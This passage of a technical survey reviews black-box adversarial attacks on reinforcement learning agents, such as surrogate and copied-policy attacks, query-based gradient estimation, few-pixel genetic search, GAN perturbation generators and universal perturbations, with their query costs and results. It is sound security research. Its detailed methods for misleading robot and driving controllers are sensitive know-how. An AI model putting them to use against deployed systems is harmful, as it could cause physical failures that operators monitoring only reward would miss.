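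The three failures were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. DroneRun at ε = 0.10 is the most informative, where the attack reached a cost of 65.6 and uniform noise reached 128.8. When Fan and colleagues computed the same objective through the victim's own network, the cost was 267.1. The last two figures come from 20 episodes, so they are rougher, but the gap is large enough to trace the problem to the surrogate's gradient, since the constraint and dynamics models did great harm when used with the victim's own network.

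Task reward was a poor guide to the damage. On MetaDrive the victim earned between 247 and 256 under attack and 256.5 without it, so an operator who monitored only the reward would see almost no change. Total cost can also mislead, because episodes that end early leave less time to accumulate it. On DroneCircle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264, but it also increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. For the main comparison on DroneCircle, Fan and colleagues used the range of budgets over which total cost still rises.

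To check that the recovered constraint mattered, they refitted it three times with the same architecture and training schedule, but on states whose demonstrator and learner labels they had shuffled. The refitted constraints could not separate safe behaviour from the learner's. The figures below are mean costs at ε = 0.10.

| Environment | No attack | Uniform noise | Scrambled constraint | Recovered constraint |
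|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The recovered constraint did better on every task, by margins of 20 to 183. However, both constraint attacks use the victim's own gradients, so the ablation shows that the constraint points in a harmful direction but not that this direction remains harmful after transfer.

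Fan and colleagues provide better evidence for that with a comparison that kept the full black-box chain. They replaced the constraint with three simpler scores that measure only how far an observation lies from the demonstrations. The recovered constraint did more harm than the best of these scores in 9 of 12 conditions on the robot tasks. At ε = 0.10 on CarCircle, for example, it reached 96.8 against 62.6. The other three conditions were the ones in which the whole attack did less harm than noise.

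### Demonstrations from a different policy

An attacker might not have recordings of the victim, so Fan and colleagues trained the three models on demonstrations from another policy for the same task, then attacked a victim that had trained independently. Across 11 pairs of policies and three budgets, the cost with borrowed demonstrations was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own. Borrowed demonstrations beat noise in 25 of the 33 conditions and the victim's own in only 19.

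The CarRun results suggest why borrowed data can do better. Violations are very rare in CarRun, and the constraint recovered from the victims' own demonstrations was useless. Replacing these with borrowed demonstrations raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another. But borrowing failed in one direction for one DroneRun pair.

The attack therefore seems to get mostly information about the task from the recordings. This makes the attack harder to prevent, because keeping the victim's logs secret helps little if somebody else publishes safe demonstrations of the same task. Attacks that used demonstrations from undefended policies also worked against many victims trained to resist perturbations.

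The main experiment used one victim per environment, and on the robot tasks the attack beat noise in 9 of 12 conditions (75%). With more victims and their own demonstrations, the figure fell to 58% (19 of 33). The attack works on average, but an attacker who can't test it on the real victim has a substantial chance of doing no better than noise.

### Demonstrations of what the attacker wants

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) describes an attack that does not require copying the victim. The attacker has demonstrations of the behaviour it wants to cause. It trains a network that reads the true observation and outputs a false one within the budget, so that the victim behaves like the demonstrations.

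The method rests on treating the victim as part of the environment. If the attacker shows the false observation ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

For the attacker, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which choosing ŝ is the action, so it can learn by trial and error without the victim's gradient. A discriminator learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the demonstrations, and the attacker's network receives a higher reward the harder they are to tell apart. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, with an optimal discriminator, maximising this reward is equivalent to bringing the victim's behaviour as close as possible to the target.

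The experiments covered two levels of access. In the black-box version, the attacker sees the victim's inputs and actions. In the no-box version, it sees only the inputs, and the discriminator compares sequences of states.

Each victim controlled a simulated robot arm in the Meta-World benchmark, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite of the task it had learned. For example, an arm trained to close a window should open it. The attack budget was ε = 0.3 on standardised readings. The demonstrations were 20 episodes from a policy fully trained on the opposite task. The score is the victim's reward on the attacker's task.

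Averaged over the ten tasks, the victims scored about 3,150 under the black-box attack and 3,030 under the no-box attack, compared with about 970 under random noise and 4,550 for the policy that supplied the demonstrations. On pressing a handle, the victim scored 4,627 under the no-box attack, slightly more than the demonstrating policy's 4,546. On opening a window, it scored only 557 under the no-box attack, against 322 under noise. No method did well on that task, including two that used the victim's weights. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the victim's habits being too far from the target.

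An attack that used the victim's weights to push each action separately towards the target averaged only about 1,500. It did not account for how one action affects the next, so planning over the whole episode helped more here than knowing the weights. The learned attack loses this advantage on images, where training a network to output a whole false observation is much harder. Yamabe and colleagues list this as a limitation.

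The term "no-box" makes the access sound more limited than it is. The victim has to act on false observations throughout the attacker's training, and the attacker sees what happens next. Fan and colleagues count this as querying, which is reasonable because the attacker chooses the victim's inputs and learns from their effects. Meta-World's physics is also deterministic, so the attacker can infer a great deal about the hidden action from the next state. Yamabe and colleagues give this as the reason the two versions did almost equally well.

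An attacker who can buy the victim as a product could train such an attack at home. An attacker targeting a single factory controller would have to make it misbehave many times before the attack worked, and the owner would probably notice. The attacker also needs to know how to do the task it wants the victim to do. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the attacker perform it by hand a few times, but their experiments used a trained policy instead.

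### How much behaviour the attacker must record

The amounts vary enormously, and they aren't directly comparable, because less recording usually goes with more of something else.

| Study | Victim's task | Recorded behaviour | What else the attacker used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Atari games | About 5.3 million observations | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Atari games and Cartpole | 500 episodes per task | Nothing |
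| Behzadan and Hsu | Cartpole | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | Rewards and 100,000 steps in a replica |
| Fan and colleagues | Simulated robots and driving | 20 episodes | Task rewards and a matching environment |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Robot arm | 20 episodes of the behaviour the attacker wants | The victim, throughout training |

Yamabe and colleagues found that their results hardly changed with only four episodes of demonstrations. That number doesn't measure how long the victim had to take part, which is the harder requirement to meet in their attack.

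Nobody has varied the amount of recording over a wide range on a demanding task while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Behzadan and Hsu come closest, but their task has only four sensor readings. The minimum recording needed there depended on the victim, since 1,000 observations were enough to make a useful copy of the PPO agent but not of the DQN agent. Copying an agent that receives images probably takes far more observations, but the 5.3 million is just the number used by one training schedule, and fewer might have been enough.

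More of the same data also has limited value. Twenty episodes of a controller driving safely down the middle of a corridor contain almost nothing about how it reacts near the edge. A few minutes of erratic driving might add much more than another twenty such episodes.

### Accurate copies with poor gradients

Zhao and colleagues predicted a Pong agent's next action with 97% accuracy, but their perturbations did not do significantly more harm than noise. This may be because their model's input included the victim's recent actions. An agent that moved its paddle up on the last step will often do so again, so a model can predict well by continuing the pattern and making little use of the image. Its gradient with respect to the image would then be a poor guide to the victim's. They didn't test this explanation, which could be done by training the model without past actions.

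A more general reason, from the theory above, is that a copy can match the victim's recorded actions and still have the wrong gradient, even if it is accurate on every possible input. Suppose the copy's score equals the victim's score plus a small error, 0.01 · sin(100x), where x is one input. The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is cos(100x), which varies between −1 and 1. If the victim's own slope is 0.5, the copy's slope has the wrong sign over about a third of the range. Distillation on scores doesn't remove this problem, since it also only matches values at the recorded points.

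Recordings determine slopes only in the directions in which the observations vary, as in the earlier example of two equally bright pixels. From one Pong frame to the next, only the ball, the paddles and occasionally the score change, while FGSM alters all 28,224 inputs. Training therefore leaves both the copy's and the victim's responses to the unchanging background largely undetermined. These responses may still agree if the two networks have similar architectures, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A robot's sensor readings mostly do vary, which should make a copy's gradients more reliable.

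Fan and colleagues tested contaminated demonstrations by adding noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replacing up to half of the episodes with random behaviour, and then retraining the attacker's models. The errors of the dynamics model and surrogate rose by up to two orders of magnitude. On CarCircle, the resulting attacks still caused between 0.71 and 1.25 times the cost of attacks from clean data. On DroneRun the ratio ranged from 0.16 to 25, so contamination sometimes made the attack far stronger. On DroneCircle, contamination lowered the cost in 14 of 15 conditions. An attacker therefore can't judge an attack's strength by how well its models fit the recordings, and the victim's owner can't rely on adding noise to released recordings as a defence.

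The attacker could add perturbed observations to the copy's training set, but would have to query the victim to get the correct outputs for them.

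## Experiments that query the victim

The gradient of a surrogate or a copy may not match the victim's. An attacker who can feed the victim inputs and read its outputs can instead estimate the victim's gradient from those outputs, or search directly for a perturbation that works. These attacks are called zeroth-order because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Their main drawback is the number of queries they need.

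### Measuring a slope from two outputs

Suppose the attacker wants to know how the loss L(x) = −log π(â | x) changes when pixel i gets brighter. The attacker raises that pixel by a small step h and reads the victim's scores, then lowers it by h and reads them again. The estimated slope is

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. This is the central difference. To see why it works, write f for the loss as a function of that one pixel and expand it on both sides:

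f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ + (h³/6)·f‴ + …

f(x − h) = f(x) − h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ − (h³/6)·f‴ + …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of f(x − h) from that of f(x + h) cancels f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing by 2h leaves f′ + (h²/6)·f‴ plus smaller terms, so halving h cuts the error to about a quarter. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the true slope is 3, and h = 0.1 gives 3.01. A one-sided difference, which compares f(x + h) with f(x), gives 3.31.

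The method comes from attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes an attack called ZOO that estimated gradients this way and did about as well as the C&W method, which needs the classifier's weights. ZOO required so many queries that its designers updated randomly chosen pixels instead of all of them.

In 2019 Xiao and colleagues used central differences to estimate gradients for attacks on reinforcement learning agents. The method needs two queries per pixel, or 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 for one image. The usual stack of four images needs 56,448, and their TORCS driving network, whose input has 12 planes of pixels, needs 169,344. An attacker could keep the count at 14,112 by shifting the same pixel in every plane at once, but would then learn only the sum of the slopes across planes. One-sided differences would roughly halve these counts, and the loss of accuracy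 might not matter much because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient.

### Sampling where the slopes are steep

Xiao and colleagues reduced the cost by assuming that steep slopes lie close together. In Pong, for example, one would expect them around the ball and the paddles. Their adaptive sampling algorithm takes a threshold θ for what counts as steep and works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random.
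2. Estimate the slope at each of them with a central difference, skipping any pixel already measured.
3. Keep the pixels whose slope is at least θ in absolute value.
4. Make the neighbours of those pixels the next set, and go back to step 2.

The loop runs for a fixed number of iterations. Pixels it never reaches keep an estimated slope of zero, so a sign attack leaves them unchanged.

The measured query counts, with standard deviations, were:

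| Budget (ε) | 10 iterations | 20 iterations | 40 iterations | 100 iterations | Every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,233 ± 50 | 2,042 ± 77 | 3,513 ± 107 | 5,926 ± 715 | 14,112 |
| 0.10 | 1,234 ± 41 | 2,028 ± 87 | 3,555 ± 87 | 6,093 ± 399 | 14,112 |

Ten iterations therefore use about 9% of the full count and 100 iterations about 42%. The budget hardly affects these numbers, which makes sense because it limits the final perturbation, not the probing. On TORCS, the attacks with sampled gradients did about as much harm as the attack that measured every pixel.

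A lemma gives the condition under which adaptive sampling finds a larger proportion of steep pixels, meaning those with a slope of at least θ, than random sampling does. It assumes that the slopes of neighbouring pixels differ by at most β, so all neighbours of a pixel with a slope of at least θ + β are steep. If a pixel's slope is between θ and θ + β, its neighbours fall below θ with some probability p₁. Adaptive sampling does better whenever p₁ is less than 1 minus the proportion of steep pixels in the whole image. If 5% of pixels are steep, p₁ only has to be below 95%.

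That condition is easy to meet, but the proof also assumes that the probabilities stay the same in every iteration. In practice they change as the search uses up a steep patch and reaches its edge, where more of the remaining neighbours are flat. The picture Xiao and colleagues offer as evidence of clustering also shows a photograph classifier's gradient, not an agent's.

Their error bound covers the case in which the search has found every steep pixel. If S of the d pixels are steep, the absolute errors add up to at most

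S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ,

where C depends on the third derivative. The first term is the central-difference error on the measured pixels, and the second is the cost of treating every other slope as zero. The bound is loose. With 353 steep pixels out of 7,056, the second term allows an error of about 6,700θ, while the steep slopes might add up to as little as 353θ.

The attack can still work well, because leaving a pixel unchanged loses only half as much of the effect as changing it in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with the gradient (3, −2, 1, −0.5), an attacker who measures only the first two slopes gets 5 of the possible 6.5, or 77%.

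### Sixty frames a second

The Atari produces 60 images a second, which gives the attacker 16.7 milliseconds for each. If one query takes a millisecond, the attacker can make 16 queries per image. Measuring every pixel would take 14 seconds, and adaptive sampling would take between 1.2 and 5.9 seconds. To keep up with the game, the attacker would need to make 846,720 queries a second to measure every pixel, or 73,980 to run ten iterations of adaptive sampling. If the agent acts only on every fourth image, the attacker has four times as long, which is still far too short for either method.

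Hardware that processes many inputs at once would help an attacker who runs the victim on their own machine, but not one attacking a live agent that accepts one observation at a time. Xiao and colleagues list both methods as too slow for real-time use, but also suggest they could be faster than FGSM because they avoid backpropagation. That suggestion seems wrong for images, since computing a gradient from the weights usually takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, and even ten iterations of sampling need more than a thousand forward passes.

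Estimating a gradient by querying the victim is harder when the input is large. Cartpole has only four sensor readings, so a full central-difference gradient takes eight queries, which an attacker could probably make between two of the victim's decisions.

When observations are images, an attacker can also use the similarity between successive frames. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* describes an attack on classifiers that needs fewer queries because it starts from prior knowledge of the gradient. It also describes LeBA, which keeps updating a surrogate model with the classifier's outputs. In a game, the gradient from the previous frame would be an obvious starting point.

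### Changing a few pixels

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, avoided estimating a gradient at all. Their attacker sees the victim's input and its action probabilities, and looks for a handful of pixels to change. For each frame it maximises

D = (highest probability among the other actions) − (probability of the original action),

with both probabilities read on the altered frame. When D is positive, a victim that always takes its most probable action has switched. If the probabilities of staying, moving up and moving down go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, D rises from −0.3 to 0.1.

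The search is a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and new brightness values. The algorithm starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best two, and replaces the rest by mixing and mutating candidates. It stops when D becomes positive or after 400 evaluations. The attack limits how many pixels change, but a changed pixel may take any value from black to white.

The victims were trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (an actor-critic method that takes more carefully scaled update steps) on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. Each had trained for 40 million steps, and Qu and colleagues ran each attack 30 times. They measured success by the fall in return. Attacking only the frames in which the victim was more certain than average, they found that:

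- On most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer almost completely defeated the agents.
- On Breakout, changing one pixel of the 7,056 in a frame cut the return of all four agents by more than half.
- On Qbert, changing two pixels took the DQN agent from about 10,000 points to 0.

These are large effects for such small changes, but a single bright pixel is not always a small change to the game. In the shrunken frame, the ball in Breakout probably covers only a pixel or two, so the attacker may be drawing a second ball, much as the ℓ1 attack on Pong did in 2017. Qu and colleagues also don't test randomly placed pixels as a baseline, which would show how much the queries contributed.

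To choose when to attack, the method computes the entropy of the victim's action probabilities and divides it by its maximum. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.10, and three equal probabilities give 1. A low value means the victim strongly prefers one action, which in Pong tends to happen when the ball is near the paddle. On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 cut the DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. The PPO agent's return also fell sharply when 27 frames were attacked. Breakout suits this method unusually well because the player loses one of five lives with each missed ball, so attacking at six well-chosen moments is nearly enough to end the game.

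Attacking those six frames takes at most 2,400 queries for the searches and about 535 to measure the entropy, roughly a fifth of what central differences need for a single image. But the attacker must make up to 400 of those queries within the time of one frame. Qu and colleagues tried starting the search from the perturbation that had worked on the previously attacked frame, and in some cases it worked again without further search. This suggests a way around the time limit, but they tested it on only four frames per game, which doesn't show that an attacker can rely on it.

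### Seeing only the chosen action

All these attacks read a score or probability for every action. Small probes reveal little to an attacker who sees only the chosen action.

Decision-based attacks get round this by measuring distances. Pick a direction in pixel space and ask how far the observation must move along it before the victim changes its action. The attacker can find that distance, d(θ) for direction θ, by binary search, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the starting range. The distance changes smoothly even though the action does not, so the attacker can look for a direction that makes it shorter. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) estimates the slope with a random vector u:

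ĝ = [d(θ + βu) − d(θ)] / β · u.

For small β, the fraction is the slope of d along u. Averaged over many random u, the estimate equals the true gradient, but any single estimate is very noisy and takes two binary searches, or about 20 queries at that precision. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* lists later methods that need fewer queries, including RayS and GeoDA. These methods were developed for classifiers, where the image being attacked stays the same while the attacker queries the model.

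If a policy samples its actions from its probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by repeating the same query. With 100 repeats, the estimate of a probability near 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.05. This is far too coarse for central differences but could be enough for a search like that of Qu and colleagues, which would then need 100 times as many queries.

An attacker can learn much more from a robot controller that outputs real numbers, because its action moves slightly whenever the input does. Two queries per sensor show how every motor command responds. If the attacker is maximising the distance from the original action, though, the search has to start from a randomly shifted observation, because the gradient and its central-difference estimate are both approximately zero at the clean one.

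### Paying for the queries in advance

An attacker can also make all the queries before the attack, use the responses to train a network that produces perturbations, and then run that network without querying the victim again. Yu and Sun did this with advRL-GAN in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They wanted to avoid relying on transfer and to produce altered images that look natural rather than covered in faint noise.

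The attack network compresses each clean frame into a short list of features and perturbs those features instead of the pixels. A generator turns the perturbed features back into an image. A discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real frames, and the generator learns to fool it. The victim acts on the altered image, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. Three further terms in the training loss push the victim towards its worst action, keep the features close to a normal distribution, and keep the change in the pixels small.

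Yu and Sun describe the attack as needing only the victim's outputs, but to compute the worst-action term, the attacker must know which action the victim ranks lowest in each clean frame. The chosen action doesn't reveal this when there are more than two actions. The attacker also needs the environment and its rewards for 800,000 training steps. Training queries the victim twice per step, on the clean frame and on the altered one, for a total of about 1.6 million queries.

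The victims were A3C agents playing six Atari games. Yu and Sun compared their attack with existing ones, using either the victim's weights or a substitute with a different architecture. The table gives average returns over ten trials for three of the games.

| Game | No attack | Best attack through a substitute | advRL-GAN | Best attack with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 44.40 | 38.23 | 3.50 |
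| Pong | 20.62 | 19.50 | −12.07 | −21.00 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,766.7 | 250 |

For Pong, the last column uses the lowest score the game allows. Yu and Sun also list a score of −22.00, which is below that minimum and must be an error. By these figures, advRL-GAN did about 90% as much damage as the white-box attack on Breakout, 79% on Pong and 50% on Chopper Command. It was far better than the best substitute attack only on Pong.

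The Pong comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks worked under different limits. The substitute attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.003, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, except for the C&W attack, which minimised the ℓ2 length of the change. advRL-GAN has no limit per pixel. Its average change on Pong was only 0.000155, but over a four-image stack the total is enough to turn about four pixels from black to white, and Yu and Sun's pictures show the change concentrated around the paddle. A fairer comparison would use an ℓ1 attack computed on a surrogate, the kind that transferred best in Huang and colleagues' 2017 experiments.

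On Pong, removing any one of the three additional loss terms raised the victim's score by 32 to 33 points, back to about its normal level. So the attack on Pong depended on information about the worst action, but also on two terms unrelated to the victim, which suggests that training is fragile. Later work still uses the attack as a baseline. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as effective without the victim's weights.

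Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, need less from the victim. Their attacker sees only the chosen action, along with the environment's rewards. Training alternates between two stages:

1. A generator adds perturbations to the images, the victim acts on them, and a "shadow" critic learns to predict the return that follows.
2. The critic stays fixed while the generator learns to make images that the critic scores low and that a discriminator can't distinguish from clean ones.

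The critic's gradient is computed with the victim's action held fixed, so it points towards images associated with low returns, much like the gradient of the value estimator that Inkawhich and colleagues trained by eavesdropping. It does not directly show which change would make the victim act badly. Unlike that estimator, the critic learns from perturbed images. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the victim's return on one walking task rose from 36 to 118.

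They also trained a world model to predict what happens next, which cut the steps in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000. The victim still had to respond 800,000 times, often to images generated by the world model.

The main experiment attacked agents that control simulated robots from camera images, with ε = 8/255. The returns below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Task | No attack | PGD with the weights | SimBA | Square | SEBA |
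|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 183 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 752 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 258 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 3 | 871 | 0 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 5 | 652 | 1 |

SimBA and Square are random searches that query the victim during the attack, 400 and 202 times per step respectively. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that SimBA takes one direction at a time, such as a single pixel, and adds or subtracts a small amount, whichever lowers the probability of the original output. After 100 such changes in perpendicular directions, the perturbation is at most ten times as long as a single change. Square tries random square patches.

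SimBA did more harm than white-box PGD on four of the five tasks. PGD pursued a different and apparently poorer objective, so this result doesn't show that access to the weights is useless. Another white-box attack, which pushes the action as far as possible from the original, cut the score on Cheetah Run to 29. The main comparison has no random-noise baseline, but Square's failure on Reacher Hard suggests that a perturbation of this size isn't harmful there by itself.

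On Atari, SEBA cut the returns of Rainbow agents from 34 to 10 on Freeway, from 21 to 3 on Pong and from 8,858 to 982 on Alien. The strongest attack with access to the weights cut them to 6, −21 and 443. SEBA therefore achieved 86%, 43% and 94% of the white-box reduction, so access to the weights was still a large advantage on Pong.

The attacker can also try to steer the agent toward a particular action. On the robot tasks, SEBA moved one chosen component of the action into a target range covering a tenth of its possible values in 91% to 99% of attempts, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD.

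Training saves queries only when the attack is long enough. SEBA's 800,000 queries would be enough to run SimBA for 2,000 steps. An attacker who wants to disturb only a few steps would use fewer queries by searching at each one, if there is time to do so.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | Queries before the attack | Queries per attacked frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences (Xiao and colleagues) | Scores of all actions | None | 14,112 for one image |
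| Adaptive sampling (Xiao and colleagues) | Scores of all actions | None | 1,233 to 5,926 at ε = 0.05 |
| Genetic search (Qu and colleagues) | Probabilities of all actions | None | Up to 400 |
| advRL-GAN (Yu and Sun) | Chosen and lowest-ranked actions, rewards | About 1.6 million | None |
| SEBA (Huang, Jin and colleagues) | Chosen action, rewards | 800,000 | None |

### Searching by outcome

Bayesian optimisation suits functions that take a lot of time or computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and its uncertainty about untried inputs to choose the most promising next trial. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses it to find small changes of state that make a controller fail. The attacker runs the controller from a slightly altered state and, without reading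 its scores or actions, records the smallest safety margin along the way, such as how far a robot's centre of mass stays above a minimum height. A negative margin means the controller has failed.

Xiong and colleagues' search found more failures than random changes did in all 20 combinations of task and controller. With a PPO controller, the rate of violations rose from 0.41% to 5.27% for the Hopper robot and from 1.47% to 11.78% for the four-legged Ant. The search moved the robot itself instead of altering its observations, so the controller received a correct reading of an unfavourable position. The results therefore can't show how easily false readings would mislead it.

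The method also struggles with many inputs. Xiong and colleagues first ran the search on all features, then repeated it on the ones that best predicted failure. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) handles images by searching a small grid and enlarging the result to fit. On an 84×84 frame, a 7×7 grid of 12×12-pixel blocks would leave 49 numbers to choose instead of 7,056. Even then, the search may be too slow to run live. To save time, *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020), which attacks a robot's route planner rather than a trained policy, replaces the optimisation with a faster approximation.

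### Repeating a moment

Central differences compare the victim's outputs on thousands of versions of the same observation. A running agent acts on each input and the environment then changes, so the next output is for a different state. To query the victim many times about one state, an attacker needs to pause the environment, reset it to that state, or use a copy of the victim.

**A pause** holds the environment still while the victim answers the attacker's queries. An experimenter can pause an emulator between frames, but not a moving car. Some decisions include a natural pause. Qu and colleagues mention treatment recommendations in intensive care, where time may pass between a patient's measurements and the action. Even then, the attacker needs the system to answer the extra queries without acting on them.

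A **reset** returns the environment to an earlier state so the attacker can try something else from there. Simulators make this easy, and Xiong and colleagues' method depends on it. A physical robot will never return to exactly the same position, and small differences would obscure the tiny changes in output that a central difference measures.

**A copy** is a second instance of the trained victim, for example inside a product the attacker has bought. Xiao and colleagues expect consumer products that use reinforcement learning to make this kind of access more common. The attacker can query the copy for as long as necessary, and its outputs match the victim's exactly if both have the same weights. But the real victim's observations still arrive live, so a copy alone doesn't remove the time limit. It is most useful for training a generator in advance. An attacker who can open the product may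 be able to read the weights anyway.

When the victim has memory, as the world-model agents described earlier do, each query can change its answer to the next one. The attacker must therefore restore the victim's memory before every query, as well as pause the environment.

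## Experiments with one perturbation reused in every state

Most of the attacks described so far need new work for every frame, such as a gradient, a few hundred queries or a pass through a trained network. An attacker who prepares one perturbation in advance only has to add it to each observation, with one addition per pixel. The attacker must still be able to alter every frame, but doesn't have to read it, pause the game or know what the victim is doing.

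An attacker can also apply a fixed pattern without rewriting the victim's memory. A Pong agent acts on a stack of four frames, and it has already stored three of them when the newest arrives. An FGSM perturbation computed on the stack changes all four, so applying it in full requires altering the stored frames. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by altering only the newest frame. With a fixed pattern, the attacker alters each frame as it arrives, and after four frames the whole stack carries the perturbation.

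### How much a fixed pattern gives up

The first-order argument from earlier shows what the attacker loses by not adapting to each frame. Let g₁, …, g_k be the gradients of the victim's loss on k frames, and let ḡ be their average. A fixed perturbation δ raises the total loss by about k(ḡ · δ), so the best choice within the budget is δ = ε · sign(ḡ). Compared with a new FGSM perturbation on every frame, it achieves

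share = (sum of the absolute values of ḡ) / (average over frames of the sum of the absolute values of g_t).

Suppose the gradients on two frames are (3, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −1). Their average is (2.5, −0.5, 0), whose absolute values add up to 3. The absolute values of the separate gradients add up to 6 and 4, or 5 on average, so the fixed pattern achieves 60% of the increase possible with a different pattern for each frame. It would achieve 100% if the gradients were the same and nothing if they were exactly opposite.

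Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, explain why the gradients might be similar in world-model agents of the Dreamer family. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is the gradient at the agent's much smaller internal state passed back through the image encoder, so it can point in only a limited number of directions even though the image has 12,288 values. The encoder's response also changes gradually during the game, so successive frames have similar gradients. Wang and colleagues used the victim's weights to compute perturbations on 600 frames and found that 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the perturbations' total squared size in every task.

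That finding supports reusing a small set of directions more than reusing a single pattern. An attacker who combines 32 directions differently on each frame still has to read the frame and compute the combination.

A smaller increase in the loss needn't mean less damage to the return, as Korkmaz's fixed directions showed on several Atari games.

### Fitting a pattern with the weights

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) adapted a method for finding universal perturbations against image classifiers. In their white-box attack, the attacker copies the victim's weights and computes the perturbation on the copy. The attacker can read the victim's memory but not write to it, and can't reset the environment.

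For an agent that scores its actions, the procedure is:

1. Record every state in one episode of the victim's normal play.
2. Turn the scores in each state into probabilities with a softmax and compute their variance. Keep the states whose variance is at least the average for the episode.
3. Start with a pattern r of zeros.
4. Go through the kept states in turn. If adding r already changes the victim's action, move on. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δr that does so, add it to r, and clip every coordinate to within ε.
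5. Measure the fooling rate, which is the share of the kept states in which r changes the action. Stop when it reaches 95% or after a set number of passes. Otherwise, return to step 4.

Step 2 discards states where the choice of action hardly matters. In the earlier Pong example, the probabilities 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07 have a variance of 0.035. When the ball is at the far end of the court, they might be 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which have a variance below 0.0001.

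For step 4, Tekgul and Marchal use DeepFool, a method that treats the network as linear near the current input. Let q be the gap between the scores of the chosen action and a rival, and let w be the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the chosen action's score. The shortest step that closes the gap is

Δr = (q / ‖w‖²) · w,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. If q is 0.3 and w is (0.5, −1), then ‖w‖² is 1.25 and the step is (0.12, −0.24). The gap closes by 0.5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.24 = 0.3, as required. DeepFool picks the rival whose boundary is closest and repeats the step, since real networks are not linear, until the action changes.

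The attack has two versions. UAP-S fits a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack. UAP-O uses one pattern for all four, which it gets by averaging w over the positions:

Δr = (q / (N‖w‖²)) · (w₁ + … + w_N), added to each of the N frames.

UAP-O is limited because it adds the same pattern to every frame. Suppose the network detects the ball's movement by subtracting an older frame from a newer one. The slopes for the same pixel then have opposite signs in the two frames, so an identical pattern on both cancels out. UAP-O could add a false ball to the picture but couldn't make it seem to move. In general, its averaged step closes less of the gap than the UAP-S step, unless the slopes are the same in every frame.

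To use UAP-S, an attacker must know which position each frame will take in the stack. Tekgul and Marchal describe a victim that builds a new state at every fourth observation, which would let the attacker match the pattern to the position. In the usual Atari pipeline, successive stacks overlap, so each stored frame moves through all four positions. Only the UAP-O pattern would still be correct after each move.

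A simpler attack, OSFW(U), averages the gradient over recorded states and takes the sign of the average, as in the derivation above. It extends OSFW, a white-box attack by Xiao and colleagues that computes the average during the first part of each episode and applies the result to the rest. OSFW(U) computes the average once and uses the result in every later episode.

### Damage to undefended agents

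Tekgul and Marchal attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They tested perturbation budgets ε of up to 0.01 and averaged each return over ten episodes. Random noise caused no significant drop in return. FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every state, was the most effective attack, and UAP-S came second in almost every case. UAP-S more than halved the return in every experiment at ε ≥ 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. At ε = 0.01, every attack destroyed the agents' performance, except against the PPO agent on Freeway.

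The table gives results for the DQN agents at ε = 0.01, with the computing times measured on Pong.

| Attack | Return on Pong | Return on Freeway | Time to prepare | Time while the game runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM on every state | −21.0 | 0.0 | None | 1.3 ms per state |
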